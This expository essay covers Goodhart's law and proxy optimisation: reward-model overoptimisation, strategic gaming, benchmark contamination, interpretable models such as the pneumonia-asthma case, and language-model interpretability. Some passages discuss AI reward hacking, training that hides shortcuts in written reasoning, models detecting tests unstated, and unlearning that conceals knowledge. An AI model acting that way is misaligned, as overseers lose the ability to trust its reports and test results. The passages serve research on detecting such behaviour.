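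In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, people who select extreme cases leave the range in which they learned how the measure relates to the target. If a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, someone who learned in ordinary weather how its readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In the causal variant, people change the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of students who sit near the front of the class and typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the link between seating and grades will probably disappear, because it arose from keen students choosing those seats.

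In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the proxy, as the contractors in Texarkana did. A remedy for one variant can be useless against another. For example, testing each pupil twice would reduce noise in the scores, but the contractors could teach the answers to both tests.

### Optimising against a learned proxy

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward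 models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one.

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. The true score followed the curve

gain in true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones:

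d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

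Distance grows very slowly with n, so someone choosing among a few hundred answers loses little by going past the peak. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself and can move it much further. The best-fitting curve for this method was d(α − β ln d), with its own values of α and β.

Gao and colleagues settled on their curve for best-of-n selection when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, which gave the curve a prospective test, and it predicted the result well.

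Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were bell-shaped and independent of quality, the shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant is mainly responsible. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

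Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance at predicting which answer the large model preferred. The team suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, but found only weak evidence for this.

The "true" score in these experiments was itself the output of a model, so the results leave out any gap between the preferences people state and what they really want. Real training could therefore go wrong in ways the curve does not capture.

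### What later work found

Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits their results. The measure of success was how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the form of the curve is uncertain.

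Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality, K is the permitted movement away from the original model (Gao's d², averaged over questions), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can learn anything about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so more data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is fairly large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40 per cent.

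Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. Formulas of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. They conclude that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. The ceiling does not show how far the true score will fall if developers ignore this advice.

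### Why the size of rare errors matters

Whether a proxy stays useful under strong selection depends heavily on its largest errors. If the measure is M = G + error, where G is the goal, and both G and the error follow bell curves with variance 1, selecting for higher scores still raises the expected G, but only half as much as it raises M. A case that scores 10 has an expected G of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected G of 10.

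Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, so that the probability density of a large error of size z falls only as 1/z³. For a case with a very high score m, an enormous error is then far more likely than an enormous G. The relative probability of each value x of G is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) × (m − x)⁻³

For large m, the second factor is roughly m⁻³(1 + 3x/m), which barely depends on x. The expected value of G is therefore only about 3/m, or 0.3 for a score of 10 and 0.15 for a score of 20. Among the top scores, a higher score now means a lower G on average.

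*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a strong Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too far harms the goal. In their model, this happens when the measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They find only a very weak version of the law when the errors are bell-shaped. The model is very basic, and real errors may depend on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of the theory that does not assume the errors and the goal are independent.

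In "Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a language model can reach an extremely high proxy score while staying close to its original behaviour, even though its true score barely improves. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails. If that is typical, heavy tails probably did not make the true score fall in Gao's experiments.

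An ordinary held-out test often misses rare scoring errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains something that makes its proxy score absurdly high. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, but a program that picks the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers would almost certainly find such an answer and choose it. A model that is accurate enough to score ordinary cases may therefore be unsuitable for choosing the best answer from a very large number.

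### Health costs in place of health needs

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a proxy that failed although nobody gamed it. American hospitals used a commercial program meant to choose the patients with the greatest health needs for extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It did not use race as an input.

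The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. When the researchers trained a model on chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14 to 27 per cent.

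The researchers found this by comparing the program's scores with separate records of illness. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would never have revealed it, however many hospitals took part. The researchers needed to know what the program had learned to predict, but they did not need to follow its calculations.

### People who respond to a rule

In "Strategic Classification" (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues treated gaming as a contest between an institution that publishes a rule and people who then change their data. In one example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If schools used this number to decide admissions, parents might buy books that nobody reads.

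Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 60, but applicants can add up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank sets the cut-off at 60, everyone who started with at least 50 will get a loan. If it sets the cut-off at 70, only people who started with at least 60 can reach it, so the bank lends to the people it intended to. Hardt and colleagues showed how to calculate nearly optimal rules of this kind for a broad class of assumptions about how difficult it is for people to change what is measured.

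This works only if the bank knows how hard it is to game the score. It also harms some applicants, because someone with an honest 65 now has to waste effort to reach 70, and is refused a loan if they can add only three points. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues tested a related method in a large field experiment in Kenya, where people had an incentive to manipulate the behaviour that a rule relied on. Rules that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to change did better than those produced by ordinary machine learning.

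### Benchmarks and written reasoning

AI companies compete on public tests, which turns those tests into targets. One such test, SWE-bench Verified, has models fix problems in real software projects and checks the results automatically. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had helped create the test, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

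Leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, but the two faults make each other worse instead of canceling out. If a check accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has seen the accepted solution has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently. Near the top of the ranking, where most models can solve the fair problems, the differences may mostly reflect memorization. This does not happen to every benchmark. After years of competition on ImageNet, the ranking of image classifiers stayed much the same when they were tested on new photographs.

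Training could also distort the written reasoning that people use to check a model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the mentions may become rare without the model taking fewer shortcuts.

Training that penalises a model's written reasoning can reduce the penalty by changing the text without changing the behaviour. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would then think it a great success. This would be the causal variant of Goodhart's law, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

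### Remedies

The simplest protection is to keep one measure out of the optimisation. If a developer chooses the best of 100 models by one noisy score, a second score with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen model is. In Gao's experiments, the proxy score was still rising when the true score fell, so the fall was visible only in the true score. The protection weakens with repeated use, like that of any held-out test. Similarly, Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote counts, although the counts had far better safeguards. He thought they were right, because jobs and power depended on votes, while few decisions had depended on the census.

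Developers can also collect new judgements during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the true score. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had tested.

Random audits discourage gaming and also measure it. Suppose cheating brings a gain g if nobody notices and a penalty F if an auditor does, and auditors check a share q of cases. Cheating does not pay when

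q × F > (1 − q) × g

If the penalty for gaming a measure is nine times the gain, auditing just over one case in ten is enough to make gaming unprofitable on average. The audit has to measure the real goal, though, or people will learn to satisfy the auditor instead. Audits can also reveal outcomes that a model's decisions would hide. For example, a bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model rejected and see how many repay.

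Using several indicators helps if their errors are independent. With one measure whose noise is as large as the real variation, half of a high scorer's lead is real. With the average of four such measures, the real share rises to 80 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to only 62 per cent, and adding more measures cannot raise it above 67 per cent. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, so averaging them should help less than averaging the same number of models with independent errors.

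A broader set of measures also protects things that a narrow one leaves out. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. He also suggests using a measure as a minimum standard, which gives people less reason to distort it than rewarding every extra point does. None of these remedies requires understanding the model's internal logic, though knowing what causes the desired outcome can help people choose measures that are harder to distort.

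### Whether opacity makes distortion likelier

The regressional variant depends on how noisy a measure is, regardless of whether the model is opaque. The causal and adversarial variants were familiar in schools and government offices long before learned models existed. The extremal variant also affects readable rules. For example, a rule that adds points for every extra word would reward absurdly long answers. The case for blaming opacity is still strongest for this variant, because a neural network can give high scores to strange inputs that nobody thought to test, and strong optimisation tends to find them.

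Gao's experiments cannot show whether opaque proxies are distorted more than readable ones, because all of the proxies were neural networks. The larger networks were distorted less, which is some evidence against the idea that more complexity means more distortion. A fair test would optimise against a readable proxy and an opaque one that were equally accurate on ordinary cases, and compare how soon the true score fell with each.

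Opacity probably makes distortion harder to foresee. Someone who reads a rule that rewards length can predict that answers will get longer. With an opaque proxy, people may not see the problem until answers are already too long. A separate measure of quality would still let them detect it, but the harm may have begun by then.

### Whether secrecy protects a measure

People cannot deliberately game a rule they know nothing about, so opacity may protect a model from gaming. Banks that issued mortgage securities, for example, could use the rating agencies' published models to design securities that barely earned a top rating. Manheim lists secret measures among the possible defences, along with random weights and choosing the measure after people have acted. He warns that secrecy can seem unfair and undermine trust, and that choosing measures afterwards leaves room for corruption.

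A model's rules are also hard to keep secret from anyone who can test it repeatedly. Suppose a bank rejects every application with a score below some whole number from 1 to 100. Someone who can submit applications with any score can find the cut-off in at most seven attempts by halving the range each time. Hiding the reward model's weights would not have slowed optimisation by best-of-n selection, which uses only the proxy's scores.

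"Strategic Classification in the Dark" (Ghalme et al., 2021) shows that keeping a decision rule secret can even make decisions less accurate. In the loan example, the bank raised its cut-off to 70 because it expected good applicants to add up to 10 points. If it keeps the new cut-off secret, a good applicant with an unaltered score of 65 may be refused because they saw no reason to add points, a mistake that publishing the cut-off would have avoided.

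A secret rule is also harder for outsiders to check. Obermeyer's team could show that the health program was biased only because they had its scores and knew its target. It is usually safer to publish the rule and keep secret which cases an auditor will check or which questions a test will contain, as teachers do when they tell students only which topics an exam will cover.

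## Studies that look inside the model

Obermeyer's team needed separate records of illness to show that the hospital program was biased. Often no such records exist, or nobody thinks to look for them. Inspecting the model may then reveal a fault that testing against outcomes would miss.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

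The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment.

A held-out test could not expose this danger, because the held-out patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care. The test measures one risk, but the decision needs another:

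risk in the records = P(death | patient's features, usual care)

risk needed for the decision = P(death | patient's features, treatment at home)

Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with asthma die after intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. A model that predicts 20 per cent scores (0.20 − 0.05)² more, for a total of 0.07, and lower scores are better. The model that would send these patients home therefore does better on the held-out test. It would also do better in a test at another hospital, or in a silent run on new patients, as long as doctors there also gave patients with asthma intensive care.

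In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, so the model is valid for that purpose but not for choosing whom to admit.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed, without confirming it, that the networks had learned the asthma pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct that pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk too.

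Someone who could run the network but not look inside it might still have found the asthma pattern by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. Testers can check each of the 46 features this way quite easily, but they cannot check every combination. Even if the 28 features that are not measured on a scale are each just yes or no, they allow more than 250 million combinations.

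### Reading a model term by term

Caruana's team later returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a model that limits how features can combine. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can view each term f as a curve or a heat map. In the pneumonia data, about one patient in ten died, which corresponds to log odds of −2.2. A fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1 to the log odds, which raises the risk of death for a patient at that average from 10 to 23 per cent. The final model had 46 terms for single features and ten for pairs, few enough for a person to read them all.

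The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had not recognised the last two patterns, although some of its models were readable. A readable model helps only if someone takes the time to read it and knows enough medicine to recognise a suspicious term.

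The curve for heart rate also revealed that the records contained no readings between 40 and 120. They gave 91 per cent of patients a heart rate of zero, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. If another hospital entered a normal heart rate as 70, the model would have no data on which to base its estimate. A held-out test would not reveal this because the held-out records also enter a normal heart rate as zero.

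Doctors can edit such a model by deleting the asthma term or changing it to show a higher risk. But they cannot estimate from the records how much higher, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. The new value is therefore a medical judgement, and the edited model would look slightly worse when tested against the old outcomes.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

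The pneumonia models learned a true pattern that would stop holding once doctors acted on it. A model can also predict well without learning the process that produces the outcomes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using planets, because physicists know the law that governs their motion.

They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a neural network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On held-out solar systems the network's R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

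F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers studied the network's inductive bias by training it a little further on a new task and watching how it generalised, rather than trying to read the law from its weights. In one test they made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled with a number calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the network had organised orbits by these quantities, the copies should have treated physically similar orbits alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

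In another test, the researchers trained the network to predict the size of the force, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

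The test was arguably unfair, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, and the network therefore had little chance to learn the masses from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and giving it some of the true values for each orbit it was tested on. The resulting formula was still wrong. The network might also contain the law in a form that this kind of further training does not draw out. The experiments cannot rule this out, but anyone who hoped to reuse the network for a new task in physics would have the same difficulty drawing out the law.

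An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict so well without learning the law. Vafa and colleagues further trained networks that predicted moves to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training had rewarded the networks only for distinctions that affect the next move. Networks that relied more on the true board also did better at new tasks, such as working out which colour had more pieces.

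A computational reliabilist can accept the planetary network for predicting ordinary orbits, but new conditions are a problem. For example, the simulations left out the pull of planets on each other. An astronomer who knows Newton's law can add that pull when two heavy planets pass close together, but the network's record gives no reason to expect it to predict such a case correctly. Vafa and colleagues did not test this case, so their result doesn't prove that the network would fail, but it is a reason to test the network before using it there.

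The failure does not show that no neural network can learn physical laws. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary network failed, which Vafa's experiments had left unclear.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

If reading a model can reveal dangers that tests miss, hospitals and courts have a reason to prefer models they can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that, for high-stakes decisions, they should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for data made up of meaningful features such as age or number of past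 offences.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. A model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, which staff enter from a survey. If they mistype 1 per cent of the entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. Judges may also not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, an omission that anybody could see in a model with three rules.

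Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data equally well, which gives a reason to expect such results. Rudin argues that if the set of accurate models is large, it will often include a simple one. Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy more by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data.

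The hospital data from Caruana and colleagues also support Rudin, with a qualification. These are AUROCs on held-out patients:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

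The additive models did as well as the opaque ones on both tasks. Only about 470 of the pneumonia test patients died, so the order in that column could be partly due to chance. Logistic regression was clearly worse at predicting readmission. Researchers who treat it as the best that interpretable models can do will therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

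However, the readmission model had 4,456 terms. Caruana's team did not examine all of them, but showed the six most important for each of three patients. A doctor can follow how any one input affects the prediction, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed among thousands of others.

Studies of social data mostly support Rudin. Complex models had little or no advantage in the Fragile Families Challenge, or in predicting civil war once researchers removed the leaks. The evidence is different for pixels, sounds and sequences of amino acids. Nobody has built a readable model that rivals AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by making them compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples. That makes the reasons for a prediction easier to see, but the network still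 computes similarity in a way that nobody can fully follow.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the task, and developers can measure it by training a readable model and an opaque one on the same data. For a score based on a few dozen facts about a patient or defendant, the loss is often close to zero. The asthma case suggests that a small loss might be worth accepting, because the model with the higher measured accuracy could have been the more dangerous one.

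### Explanations that do not match the model

Many developers keep the opaque model and use a second program to explain it. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the first, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the model computes, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

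An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. In American data, race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores that were calculated without it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. The scores could still harm Black defendants unfairly, but the imitation was poor evidence of how COMPAS calculated them.

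Saliency maps mark parts of an image without showing what the network does with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph looks almost the same as the map for "flute" in the same photograph. Someone who saw only the husky map might think the network had recognised the dog's face.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test for saliency maps in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change drastically. With some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, the map barely changed. It still outlined the object, much like the output of a program that only finds edges and uses no trained network. Maps from other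 methods, such as plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did change.

The maps that failed look convincing because people can see the object in them. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead people about what matters.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of a program's explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. That seems too strong for researchers who use an explanation as a lead to test. DeGrave's team did this with their COVID-19 network. Swapping the letters on the X-rays gave good evidence about whether the network relied on them, even if the maps were not generally faithful. A doctor who has a few minutes to assess one patient usually can't run such a test.

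### Whether seeing inside helps people catch errors

Even a perfectly faithful view of a model is useful only if people notice what is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether they do in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and the researchers either showed or hid its weights.

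People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good advice more closely than other participants did. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued. Participants who saw the weights were worse at correcting this error. The extra numbers probably distracted them from the apartment's unusual features, since the difference largely disappeared when the researchers pointed those features out.

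The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they judged one case at a time, whereas Caruana's experts examined a whole model before anyone used it. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine that kind of review, but it is evidence against relying on a model's transparency to help users catch its errors.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues got a similar result with professionals in "Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients" (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. Some of the AI advice came from ordinary models, and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged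 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The maps for the biased models marked areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias. But showing the maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help.

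Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2024 study by Drew Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or a similar image from an earlier patient. Physicians who saw the box made the correct diagnosis more often when the advice was right (93 per cent against 85), but slightly less often when it was wrong (24 per cent against 26).

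Other experiments have found a benefit. Also in 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues gave heat maps to factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and to radiologists looking for lung lesions. The workers were nearly 8 percentage points more accurate than colleagues who saw only the model's score, and the radiologists were nearly 5 points more accurate than theirs. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a possible reason in 2023. In their experiments, people solved mazes with AI help, and explanations reduced blind reliance on the AI when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

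That account fits many of these results. A worker can check the marked spot for a scratch, but a clinician who sees a mark on an X-ray still has to decide what is wrong with the patient. Even a faithful mark on a mammogram would not help anyone check a predicted five-year cancer risk of 4 per cent.

### The inside of large language models

Language models are much harder to inspect than a pneumonia score, and more depends on inspecting them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain its models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but a full account of the mechanisms has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes the shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025)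 explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Lindsey also considers this work urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only a model's text may therefore miss more of what leads to its answers.

One of the more promising tools translates internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The tool consists of two further copies of the model:

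1. The first copy turns an activation into a written description.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that left out important information would make the reconstruction worse. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers. The auditors checked these findings with other methods. Outcome tests are likely to miss this unstated test detection, and if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

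Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers cannot check the tool's descriptions directly. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* acknowledges this and instead uses how well activations can be reconstructed from the descriptions. Reconstruction is therefore a proxy for truth, and it can fail. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the tool began its training with deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The copy of the model that reconstructs the activations had presumably learned to decode the false statements, much as two people can agree that "rain" means "sunshine".

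Normal tools start from plausible guesses and do better than this, but Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts some of them, warns that their output can still be fabricated. Anthropic already uses tools that put internal activity into words as a basis for monitoring its models in production. Its team considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had long thought that networks packed unrelated ideas into the same neurons. One of their main examples was an image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense. Cammarata attributes this mostly to flaws in that network's design and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements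 to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Someone who understood every neuron would still not know how they combine, which is the difficulty Creel described in large programs. Practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, identified neurons in language models that respond to harmful text. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

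The neurons were more useful for checking whether a model has lost knowledge, which tests of its answers can get wrong. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and take a low score on questions about it as a sign that the knowledge is gone. By examining the neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
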